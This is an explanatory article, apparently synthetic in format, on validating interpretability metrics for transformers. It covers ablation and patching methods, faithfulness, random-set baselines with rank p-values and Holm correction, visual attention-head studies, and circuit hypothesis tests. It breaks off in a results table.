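# Validating interpretability metrics against random baselines and components with known roles

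## What an interpretability metric claims and how the claim can be checked

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out what its parts compute. Most recent work is on transformers, the networks behind today's language models. In a typical study, researchers pick one narrow behaviour, score each part of the network by how much it matters to that behaviour, and keep the high-scoring parts as a circuit, a subset that supposedly carries out the behaviour. Any rule that produces such scores is a metric. A score amounts to a causal claim about how much changing a part would change the behaviour. This claim can be false, since a metric may give high scores to parts that have nothing to do with the behaviour and low scores to parts that do.

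### Components and edges

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to 1, and then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions in proportion to the weights. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Both add their output to a running total, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write for token i at layer l as

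h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and f is the output of its MLP layer. The running total h is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into one score per word in the vocabulary, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

Layers only add to the stream, so an early head's output is still part of the sum that a much later layer takes as input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) therefore draws connections, called edges, between parts many layers apart as well as between neighbours. It counts about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this field's work, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. "Component" covers anything in a network that a researcher can score or remove, whether a head,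 an MLP layer, a neuron (a single entry of a vector), a learned feature (a pattern that a separate training procedure finds in the vectors) or an edge.

### The indirect object identification task

The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One can solve the task by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. This logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. That percentage compares only the two names, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*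 (2026) scores the model on the expected next token and reports 79.7% accuracy on the same task.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | What its heads do on the example prompt |
| --- | --- |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
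| Induction heads | Signal the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the name movers' job when a researcher removes those |

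Some of the labels have weaker support than others. Wang and colleagues list checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they did not have time to run.

### Three ways to remove a component

To learn what a component contributes, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output with something else and observe the result. The score depends on which replacement they choose.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They suspect that later parts of the network rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant, so zeroing it would disrupt more than the component's own function.

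Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. "Interpretability in the Wild", which studied indirect object identification (IOI), averaged over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name repeats. The average can still be a value that the component never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre, where there are no outputs.

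Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on one other input, so the replacement is always a value the network really generates. However, the choice of that input affects what the ablation measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, points out that swapping a name for a random one changes the IOI task from producing the right name to preferring the right name to a random one.

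### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching applies this idea to one component at a time. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run a corrupted prompt. For IOI this can be the same sentence with "Mary gave an apple to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John".
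3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but put the stored clean output of one component in place of its own and let everything downstream recompute.

If the logit difference moves back towards its clean value, the component carries information that the answer depends on. Dividing the recovery by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives a score that usually lies between 0 (no recovery) and 1 (full recovery). This patch tests whether restoring the component is enough to bring back some of the behaviour. Researchers also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the behaviour needs the component. To score an edge between two components, they patch the sender's output only where it feeds into the receiver.

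This takes a separate run for every component, so scoring all the edges of GPT-2 small means some 32,000 runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from calculus:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Make one backward pass through the clean run. This gives, for every component at once, the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that component's output, meaning the rate at which the logit difference would change under a small nudge.
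4. Multiply the change in output by the gradient: effect ≈ (corrupted output − clean output) · gradient.

Two forward passes and one backward pass now cover the whole network. The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes at a constant rate between the clean output and the corrupted one, which is often false. If the gradient is near zero at the clean point, a component gets a score near zero even when replacing it would change the answer. A common fix, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two outputs (Mueller and colleagues use five). *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that plain attribution patching on edges yields much less faithful circuits than the version with integrated gradients.

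### Faithfulness

Patching scores single components. To score a whole circuit C, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the measure of performance, usually the average logit difference. m(full) is its value for the intact model, and m(empty) is its value after ablating everything. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 1.0, and the circuit alone 2.5. Then f = (2.5 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.5, so the circuit recovers half of the behaviour. Dividing 2.5 by 4.0 would give 0.63, because it would include the preference for the right name that exists without the circuit. The definition of empty varies a little. Mueller and colleagues ablate all components, whereas *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*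 (2024) defines the baseline by ablating all heads.

The value of f can exceed 1. If the circuit in the example had a logit difference of 4.6, f would be 1.2. A researcher could get this result simply by leaving out heads that push against the right answer, as the negative name movers do. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for one circuit and 3.48 for another. The second value indicates a poor match, since that circuit behaves much more extremely than the model it should explain. A circuit meant to capture the model's full mechanism should have f close to 1, whether above or below.

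Faithfulness is also measured in other ways. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, which was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, and concluded that their circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as a divergence between the two output distributions, so 0 is perfect. It also measures sufficiency, as the circuit's accuracy when all other edges are resample-ablated, and necessity, as the accuracy of what remains without the circuit, which should fall to nearly zero.

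### Two questions that are easy to confuse

A high faithfulness score is evidence that a particular circuit is right only if the metric reliably distinguishes right circuits from wrong ones, which is a separate question.

Results for the IOI circuit give a reason to doubt faithfulness scores. Wang and colleagues built a naive baseline circuit without the backup and negative name movers. It scored better on faithfulness than the complete circuit, with a gap to the full model of 0.1 rather than 0.46. But when they removed the same heads from both the naive circuit and the full model, the model performed far better than the circuit. The model had backup components that the circuit lacked, and the faithfulness score did not reflect this difference.

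In *GKnow* (2026), a study of how language models handle gender, a circuit found on stereotype prompts was more faithful on a pronoun-based task than the circuit found on that task itself. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines "strong circuit non-uniqueness" as two circuits with little overlap both staying within a small tolerance of the full model's accuracy. When this happens, a faithfulness score is not enough to determine which of the two circuits the model uses, or whether it uses both.

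The sharpest contrast comes from exact activation patching on edges, the slow method that attribution patching approximates. Mueller and colleagues measured the average distance of f from 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a perfect score is 0. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.75. They then tested the method on a network they had trained to implement an IOI circuit of their choosing, so they knew which edges belonged to it. Here they used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it, for which chance is 0.5. Exact patching got 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random scores, and the GPT-2 result would not have revealed this problem on its own. This is one small network, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that they may have run the method on too few examples, or that scoring edges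 one at a time misses their joint effects.

Conmy and colleagues ask whether a method finds the subgraph that implements the network's algorithm and whether it leaves out components that play no part in it. Answering either question requires cases where something about the right answer is already known.

### Why a plausible result is not evidence

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Of 8,064 small volumes of tissue, 16 passed a threshold of p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would pass by chance in that many tests, and none of the 16 passed after correction for the number of tests.

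Circuit discovery has the same problem. A ranking of 32,000 edges will always have some at the top, even if the scores are meaningless, and someone who studies those edges for long enough will probably find a plausible way to explain them. Correcting for the number of tests is not always enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports of plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, and notes that in the harder cases the effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network.

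### Three checks on a metric

A researcher can check a metric by testing how well it separates circuit components from random ones, how it ranks components with known roles, and whether it responds to changes that should matter but not to changes that should not.

Separation is the least demanding claim. To test it, the researcher scores the supposed circuit and many random sets of the same size, and checks whether the circuit scores better. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of 75 circuits scored better than all 100 of its random edge sets. How strongly such a result supports the metric depends on the random sets. Most edges in a large model have little to do with any one task, so even a crude metric may score a circuit better than a random set.

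Ordering components correctly is a stricter test, because the metric must get the differences within the circuit right. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a measure of a head's direct contribution to the answer should put the name movers high, the negative name movers below zero, and the backup heads low as long as the name movers are intact. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected when its patching effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They detected both negative name movers when they measured the effect by logit difference, but only one when they used the probability of the right name. If the labels are correct, logit difference is the better metric for detecting these heads.

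To test a metric's sensitivity, the researcher changes something and checks how the scores respond. They should stay roughly the same on a fresh sample of similar prompts, and they should collapse when the network's weights are scrambled, because scrambling destroys the mechanism. Some changes fall between these two, and their results are harder to interpret. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in two ways, by swapping in the other name and by adding random noise to the token's vector. With probability as the metric, the swap detected one of three name movers and three of four S-inhibition heads, while the noise detected none of the name movers and two of the S-inhibition heads. The noise also gave one early head a negative score, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention from the second "John" to the first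 had largely disappeared under the noise, so the negative score may be an accurate measurement of a head that the noise had broken, rather than a fault in the metric.

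## Comparing chosen components with random sets of components

A score for a set of components is hard to judge on its own. If ablating 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 2, the reader needs to know how ablating 26 other heads would change it. Random sets give that comparison only if they resemble the chosen set and the researcher measures them the same way on the same prompts.

If earlier work established the chosen set, as with the IOI circuit, a researcher can score it with the metric being tested, and a higher score than random sets get is evidence for the metric. This test doesn't work if the metric itself picked the set, because the 100 heads with the highest scores will always outscore 100 random heads, even if the scores are noise. The researcher then needs a second measurement, usually an ablation.

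### Setting up the comparison

The researcher has five choices to make, preferably before seeing any scores:

1. The pool, meaning the components that a random set may contain.
2. The properties that each random set must share with the chosen set, such as the number of components and their layers.
3. The number of random sets to draw.
4. The statistic that places the chosen set among the random ones.
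5. The correction for multiple tests, if several sets or several metrics go through the same comparison.

The pool used for random sets matters most in small networks. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) studied a transformer that sorts sprays of particles from a collider by whether a top quark produced them. A circuit of six of its 16 heads kept 97.3% of the full model's classification score, but it reached only the 96th percentile of random six-head subsets, so about one random subset in 25 did at least as well. The small pool is probably part of the reason, because a random six-head subset contains 2.25 of the circuit's heads on average. There are only 8,008 possible subsets, few enough to score every one instead of sampling.

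Excluding the circuit's own heads from the pool removes the overlap but biases the test in the circuit's favor. If the six chosen heads out of 16 scored highest only by chance, the other ten would be worse than average, and the circuit would beat sets drawn from those ten more easily than sets drawn from all 16. The difference is usually small in a network with a thousand heads.

Random sets should match the chosen set in size because removing more components usually does more damage. They should also match it in any other property that could raise the score without being connected to the mechanism. The most common such property is layer. For heads that process images, another is attention mass, the share of a head's attention that goes to the image. However, the random sets should not be matched on what the metric measures. If the metric measures direct effect on the answer, and the random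 sets must have the same direct effect as the chosen set, even a perfect metric will find no difference. Sets of edges need further conditions because random edges rarely form a path from input to output.

### Why the sets should match in layer

The IOI circuit shows how well a metric can score using depth alone. The metric here gives each head in GPT-2 small its layer number, from 0 to 11, as its score. The table lists the 26 circuit heads from Wang and colleagues, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9. Ties count as half in the AUROC, so each circuit head gets one point for every non-circuit head in an earlier layer and half a point for every non-circuit head in its own layer.

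| Layer | Circuit heads | Other heads in this layer | Other heads in earlier layers | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1, 0.10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | none | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 11 | 22 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 11 | 33 | 38.5 |
| 4 | 4.11 | 11 | 44 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | 9 | 55 | 178.5 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 11 | 64 | 69.5 |
| 7 | 7.3, 7.9 | 10 | 75 | 160 |
| 8 | 8.6, 8.10 | 10 | 85 | 180 |
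| 9 | 9.0, 9.6, 9.7, 9.9 | 8 | 95 | 396 |
| 10 | 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.7, 10.10 | 6 | 103 | 636 |
| 11 | 11.2, 11.9, 11.10 | 9 | 109 | 340.5 |

The points add up to 2,086. There are 26 × 118 = 3,068 pairs of a circuit head and a non-circuit head, so AUROC is 2,086/3,068, or about 0.68. A metric that uses no information about names, attention or the task scores well above chance because half of the circuit is in the last three layers.

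Comparing with random sets drawn from all 144 heads would not reveal this. The AUROC of such sets averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The layer number would easily pass the test, because its AUROC of 0.68 is nearly three standard deviations above that average and only about one random set in 500 would reach it.

The metric fails completely when the random sets are layer-matched. Like the circuit, each set then has two heads from layer 0, none from layer 1, one from layer 2 and so on. Its layer numbers are the same as the circuit's, so its score is too. Comparing heads only within their own layer gives the same result for AUROC, because all 226 pairs are ties and the AUROC is therefore 0.5.

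Most of this depth advantage comes from the eight backup name movers, which are all in layers 9 to 11. Wang and colleagues describe their selection of these heads as arbitrary. They kept heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2% after the name movers were removed. If these eight are counted as non-circuit heads, the AUROC of the layer number falls to 0.55. So the advantage a metric can gain from depth depends on which heads the researchers included in the circuit.

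Layer matching also has drawbacks. A layer-matched test doesn't measure a metric's ability to find the right layers, which is valuable in itself. Matching also leaves few components to sample from. Layer 10 has six circuit heads and six others, so if the random sets exclude circuit heads, every set has to include the same six heads from that layer. It is sensible to report comparisons with both layer-matched and unmatched sets. If the chosen components outperform only the unmatched sets, the metric may be tracking depth.

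### The rank p-value and the number of draws

Suppose the researcher draws R random sets and b of them score at least as high as the chosen set. The rank p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

The formula counts the chosen set as one more draw. If the chosen set were no different from the random sets, each of the R + 1 sets would be equally likely to come first, so the chosen set would come first with probability 1/(R + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can produce. Strictly, the argument holds only if the random sets come from a pool that includes the chosen components. In the layer-number example, every layer-matched set ties with the circuit, so b = R and p = 1.

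With one random draw, the rank test's p-value cannot be lower than 0.5, so the test gives no evidence however far the chosen set beats its random control. With 20 draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

That threshold assumes a single test. A researcher who tries 12 sets at 0.05 each has up to a 46% chance of at least one false success, if the tests are independent. Holm's correction reduces this risk by sorting the p-values and multiplying the smallest by 12, the next by 11, and so on, then raising any adjusted value that is lower than the one before it to match. The smallest adjusted value is 12/(R + 1) at best, so R must be at least 239 for it to be 0.05 or less.

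| Random sets drawn | Smallest possible p | Smallest possible p after Holm correction for 12 tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.12 |
| 239 | 0.0042 | 0.050 |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 0.048 |

A set that misses significance after correction may therefore have missed it only because of the number of draws.

Two other numbers should accompany the p-value. The first is the raw difference between the chosen set's score and the random sets' mean, because the chosen set can outrank every random set by a tiny amount if the random sets barely vary. The second is that difference divided by the random sets' standard deviation, which shows how far outside the random range the chosen set lies, even when the p-value is already as low as the number of random sets allows.

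Testing on more prompts does not make up for drawing too few random sets. Testing one chosen set and one random set on a thousand prompts gives a precise estimate of the difference between those two sets, but no information about how another random set would have scored.

### Two studies with one random draw each

Two papers from 2026 show why this matters. Both look for heads that handle images in vision-language models, which take in a picture and text and answer in text. The model turns each picture into a series of image tokens, which the heads can attend to just as they attend to words.

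Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads (36 layers of 32). They showed the model strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in a given panel. They scored each head by the attention it sent from the last token of the prompt to that panel, averaged over the six panels and 500 strips. They then steered the 100 highest-scoring heads by forcing their attention onto one panel while asking the model about the strip in general. A second language model judged which panel the answer described. The answer matched the steered panel 83.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% when they steered random heads and 16.7% for guessing.

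Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, asked models to draw a box around a described object in a photograph. They scored heads by how much the answer tokens attended to the correct region, then masked (switched off) the top 20. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this left 7.5% of the boxes correct, compared with 86.0% when 20 random heads were masked. Most of the wrong answers were still properly formatted boxes in the wrong place, which is some evidence that the masking had not simply broken the model.

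These differences are large, but the controls are weak. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, report that *Gaze Heads* used a single random draw of 100 heads from layers 20 to 35, and *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* used a single random draw of 20 heads outside the detected set. The *Gaze Heads* baseline matches depth only roughly, because the top gaze heads are concentrated in layers 20 to 28. With only one random draw each, neither result could reach a p-value below 0.5 on the rank test.

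*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a later paper, compares its own heads with the published gaze heads, and depth matters there as well. It identifies 32 heads that read the image during its tasks, and 23 of them are in the published top 100. Chance would give 32 × 100/1,152, or 2.8. If all 100 published heads lie in layers 19 to 34, limiting the pool to those layers raises the expected overlap to about 6, still far below 23, so shared depth alone doesn't explain the overlap. The paper also classes 16 heads as relay heads, and 4 of them are in the top 100, but this overlap may be due only to shared depth. Chance gives 1.4 when the pool includes every layer. The relay heads lie in layers 19 to 35, and if all 100 published heads do too, the pool shrinks to 544 heads and the expected overlap rises to 2.9.

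### Kadir and Sonntag's twelve head-sets

Kadir and Sonntag put both kinds of heads through both kinds of test, with many random sets. They treated each published score as a combination of three choices and ran every combination on Qwen3-VL-8B:

- The query names either a position ("the N-th panel from the left") or an object ("Find the truck").
- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, from the tokens of the question, or from the tokens of the answer.
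- The pictures are comic strips or strips of everyday photographs from the COCO collection.

These choices give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 settings, each with its own list of the top 100 heads. Lists from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when the pictures changed, 55 when the query changed, and 49 when the source of the attention changed. Because the list depends on these choices, there is no single set of visual heads for a random test to confirm.

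They then measured two things for each set, reading the model's probabilities for the answer letters directly, with no generated text and no judge.

The Contrastive Evidence-Region Steering score (CERS) measures whether the heads can steer the answer. The model sees a grid of four pictures and a question with four options, each of which corresponds to one picture. The heads are forced to attend to the correct picture in one run and to a wrong one in the other:

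CERS = P(correct | steer to correct picture) − P(correct | steer to wrong picture)

The Necessity Contrast Score (NCS) measures whether the model needs the heads. Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads from attending to the image and recorded how much the probability of the right answer fell. They did this once with a picture that contained the answer and once with an unrelated picture, and subtracted the second fall from the first:

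NCS = fall with matching picture − fall with unrelated picture

For each of the 12 sets, 20 random sets were drawn with the same number of heads in each layer as the original set. For two of the original sets, 250 random sets were drawn.

| Pictures | Query | Attention from | NCS | NCS rank p | CERS | Mean CERS of random sets | CERS rank p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comics | Position | Last token | −0.009 | 1.0 | −0.003 | −0.039 | 0.43 |
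| Comics | Position | Answer | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.033 | −0.079 | 0.24 |
| Comics | Position | Question | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.139 | 0.061 | 0.33 |
| Comics | Object | Last token | 0.002 | 0.38 | −0.303 | 0.303 | 1.0 |
| Comics | Object | Answer | 0.030 | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.173 | 0.62 |
| Comics | Object | Question | 0.116 | 0.004 | 0.173 | −0.086 | 0.14 |
| COCO | Position | Last token | −0.002 | 0.86 | 0.159 | 0.092 | 0.38 |
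| COCO | Position | Answer | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.073 | 0.025 | 0.43 |
| COCO | Position | Question | 0.036 | 0.048 | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.24 |
| COCO | Object | Last token | −0.002 | 0.76 | −0.132 | 0.257 | 0.81 |
| COCO | Object | Answer | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.084 | 0.43 |
| COCO | Object | Question | 0.126 | 0.004 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.43 |

### Necessity separates some sets from random ones

The random sets had almost no effect on the necessity score, with means within 0.004 of zero. The two sets chosen from object queries and question tokens scored 17.5 and 19.2 standard deviations above their 250 random sets, and none of the 500 random sets matched them. Both have a Holm-adjusted p of 0.048, the lowest value that 250 draws allow.

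The sets from question tokens with position queries also scored higher than all of their random sets, but each had only 20 random sets, too few for any score to remain significant after the correction. Kadir and Sonntag avoid this problem by testing the choice of token directly across the 400 test questions. Heads from question tokens had an NCS 0.083 higher than heads from the last token (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰). This p-value accounts for variation between questions but not between random sets.

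The two results that stand out are less independent than they look, since the two sets share 85 of their 100 heads. The effect is also modest in absolute terms, as masking either set lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.995 to about 0.88.

Comparing the heads with random sets does not show whether they carry information about the question or whether masking them just damages the model. NCS was supposed to cancel out general damage by subtracting the drop in the right letter's probability on unrelated pictures. But the model is at chance on those pictures even before masking, with a probability of 0.217 for the "right" letter among four, so that probability has little room to fall, and in practice NCS is just the drop on the matching picture.

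Kadir and Sonntag therefore built sets of heads that should cause general damage, and masked their attention to the image too. These were the 100 heads that attend most to the first token (where many heads direct attention they do not use), the 100 that attend most to text, all 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. The damage sets scored between −0.001 and 0.025, against 0.125 for the COCO set in the same experiment. In a second version, which replaced the unrelated picture with a question that the text alone could answer, the damage sets scored at most 0.010 and the COCO set 0.112. Masking attention to text instead did cause damage, lowering performance on the text question by 0.23 to 0.78 for every damage set except the first-token heads.

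This control is weaker than it seems. Blocking attention to the image has little effect on heads that attend mostly to text, so they would score low in any case. Heads that attend to the image are a better comparison, and the 100 with the most attention to it scored −0.002, no better than their own random controls. The necessity effects also remained in comparisons with random sets matched on both layer and image attention, though these sets cover a narrower range of image attention than the discovered sets.

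The best evidence comes from a separate test with a grid of four pictures. Kadir and Sonntag hid only one picture from the heads, either the one with the answer or another of the same size, and took the difference between the two runs. General damage should affect both runs equally. All eight sets from question or answer tokens scored between 0.18 and 0.38, out of a possible 0.716, while the 100 random sets for each stayed within 0.002 of zero. The four sets from the last token scored at most 0.007. Two of those four still beat all 100 random sets, with scores of 0.004 and 0.001, because the random scores were so close together. Judged only by their p-value of 0.01, these two would have counted as successes.

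These results are fairly favorable to *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*. If random masking varies as little on its tasks as it does here, choosing a different random set of heads would not have closed a gap of nearly 80 points. Park and colleagues also masked random heads on seven other benchmarks in four models. Accuracy changed by between −4.6 and +3.4 points, while masking the retrieval heads lowered it by 9.4 to 41.3 points.

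### Steering does not

By contrast, none of the 12 sets steered better than its layer-matched random sets. The lowest rank p-value was 0.14, for a set that 2 of its 20 random sets matched or beat. The set with the highest necessity score had a CERS of 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147.

The random sets did steer, but their effects varied widely, with single draws ranging from −0.34 to +0.84. A head-set with a CERS of 0.17 would look strong compared with the lowest draw and useless compared with the highest, so a paper with one random draw could have reported either result. Layer does not explain the spread, because 20 random sets with identical layer counts still differed by as much as 1.1. Attention to the image does not explain it either, since five summaries of that attention together accounted for 3% of the variance.

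The choice of matching made some difference. Four of the sets chosen with position queries beat all 20 random sets when the random sets were also matched on image attention. With only 20 draws and 12 settings, this result cannot remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and these random sets varied just as widely.

Some of Kadir and Sonntag's own comparisons use only one random set, a weakness they criticise. On a group of 11 pointing tasks, heads found with the *Gaze Heads* method scored 0.139 and one random set scored 0.102, or 73% as much. The difference, with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 880 questions, shows that the discovered heads steer better than that particular random set. Given the spread above, another random set could have reversed the order. The same caution applies to their tests on further benchmarks, where each discovered set steered better than its single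 random control.

These results do not directly overturn the 83.1% in *Gaze Heads*, because Kadir and Sonntag used a different task, with photographs in a grid and a choice of letters, and did not repeat the comic-strip test with many random sets. Gandikota and Bau also found that their gaze heads beat the random control in all ten models they tried, although for each model they used the number of heads at which the gaze heads did best. It is still unknown how much the results on the comic strips would vary between random sets of heads.

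The strength of the steering may also matter. Kadir and Sonntag steered by adding a number β to a head's raw attention scores for the chosen picture and subtracting it for the rest of the image. They used β = 10,000, the default in the *Gaze Heads* code. Attention weights depend exponentially on the raw scores, so at this strength practically all of a head's attention goes to the chosen picture, leaving almost none for the text. Steering almost any 100 heads this strongly might disturb the answer. At β = 3, steering multiplies the chosen picture's weight relative to the text by only about 20.

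In a pilot with β = 3, the two sets with the highest necessity scores reached a CERS of 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Heads found by the *Gaze Heads* method on comics scored 0.308, compared with an average of −0.134 for their random sets. All three scored higher than every one of their random sets, but the heads found by the same method on COCO photographs did not (0.027, compared with an average of 0.072). With five random sets per setting, the lowest possible p-value was 0.17, so the pilot cannot show that weak steering is specific to the discovered heads. The differences are large enough to justify repeating the pilot with at least 239 random sets.

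## Testing a whole circuit against random circuits

A circuit made of edges needs a different random control than a set of heads does, because its edges have to carry information all the way from the prompt to the answer. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) built such a control and applied it, along with some stricter tests, to six circuits from the literature. When a metric has picked the edges, tests like these provide the second measurement needed to check whether its high scores are meaningful.

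### Why the random edges have to form paths

If the control circuits are made by drawing the same number of edges at random, most small draws produce a circuit that cannot work at all. Of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, only 157 lead into the logits (one from the input, one from each of the 144 heads and one from each of the 12 MLP layers). A random draw of 100 edges misses all 157 about 60% of the time. It may also miss every edge that leaves the input, or include edges at both ends but no path between them. When everything outside a circuit is resample-ablated and the circuit has no path from input to output, the model just produces its output on the corrupted prompt, which almost any working circuit will beat.

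Larger draws usually do connect, but many of their edges have no effect. About one edge in six leads into a head in the last layer. Such a head has only two outgoing edges, one to the last MLP layer and one to the logits, and a random draw of 1,000 edges includes neither for about 94% of these heads. A random set of 1,000 edges is therefore effectively smaller than a real circuit of the same size.

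Shi and colleagues define a circuit as a set of edges that connects the input to the output, and they sample random circuits that fit this definition:

1. Start at the input with an empty circuit.
2. Follow a random edge to a later component, then another from there, until the walk reaches the logits.
3. Add every edge on this path to the circuit.
4. Repeat from the input until the circuit has at least k edges.

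Every edge now lies on a complete path, but the random circuits can still differ from the tested one in other ways. If the walk chooses among outgoing edges with equal probability, its first step skips the first six of GPT-2 small's 12 layers about half the time, so late components turn up more often than early ones. A researcher who wants to match the random circuits by layer still has to do so separately.

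### Three tests for an ideal circuit

Two of the six circuits come from small transformers whose true circuits are known because a compiler called Tracr built them from written programs. One reverses a sequence and the other computes what proportion of the tokens are "x". The other four circuits come from trained networks. The IOI and greater-than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The greater-than task is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The induction circuit, in a two-layer network, repeats whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer network, predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

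Shi and colleagues first tested three properties that an ideal circuit would have. In each test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the property, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis.

**Equivalence.** An ideal circuit should do as well as the full model, so on a random prompt each should be about equally likely to get the higher score. With a tolerance of 0.1, the null hypothesis is

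|P(circuit scores higher than model) − 0.5| < 0.1

The test counts the prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the differences. It therefore fails a circuit that always scores slightly below the model but passes one that scores far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest.

The independence test checks whether a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task. If it does, the complement (the model with the circuit's edges ablated) should retain no information about the task. The null hypothesis is that the complement's score is statistically independent of the full model's score. Shi and colleagues measured the dependence between the two scores with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which can detect both linear and nonlinear relationships. They then shuffled the model's scores across prompts many times and counted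 how often the shuffled data showed more dependence than the real data.

**Minimality.** An ideal circuit has no unnecessary edges. Removing an edge e changes the circuit's score by an average of

δ(e, C) = mean over prompts of |score of C − score of C without e|

To judge whether this change is large, the researcher needs to know what removing an unnecessary edge does, without knowing which edges are unnecessary. Shi and colleagues get around this with inflated circuits:

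1. Add a random path from input to output to the circuit, with at least one edge that the circuit did not have.
2. Remove one of the new edges and record the change in score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times for the GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others.
4. Compare the change from removing each original edge with these changes.

The null hypothesis for an edge is that its removal has a larger effect than more than 90% of these random removals. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, the circuit isn't minimal. To correct for multiple tests, Shi and colleagues divide the significance level of 0.05 by the number of edges (the Bonferroni correction). The method relies on the assumption that the added paths are useless, which is reasonable for most random paths but not guaranteed.

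| Circuit | Share of prompts on which the circuit beats the model | Equivalence | p-value for independence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracr, proportion | Always tied | Pass | 1.000 | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversal | Always tied | Pass | 1.000 | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 0.03 | Fail | 0.669 | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | 0.24 | Fail | 0.01 | Fail | Fail |
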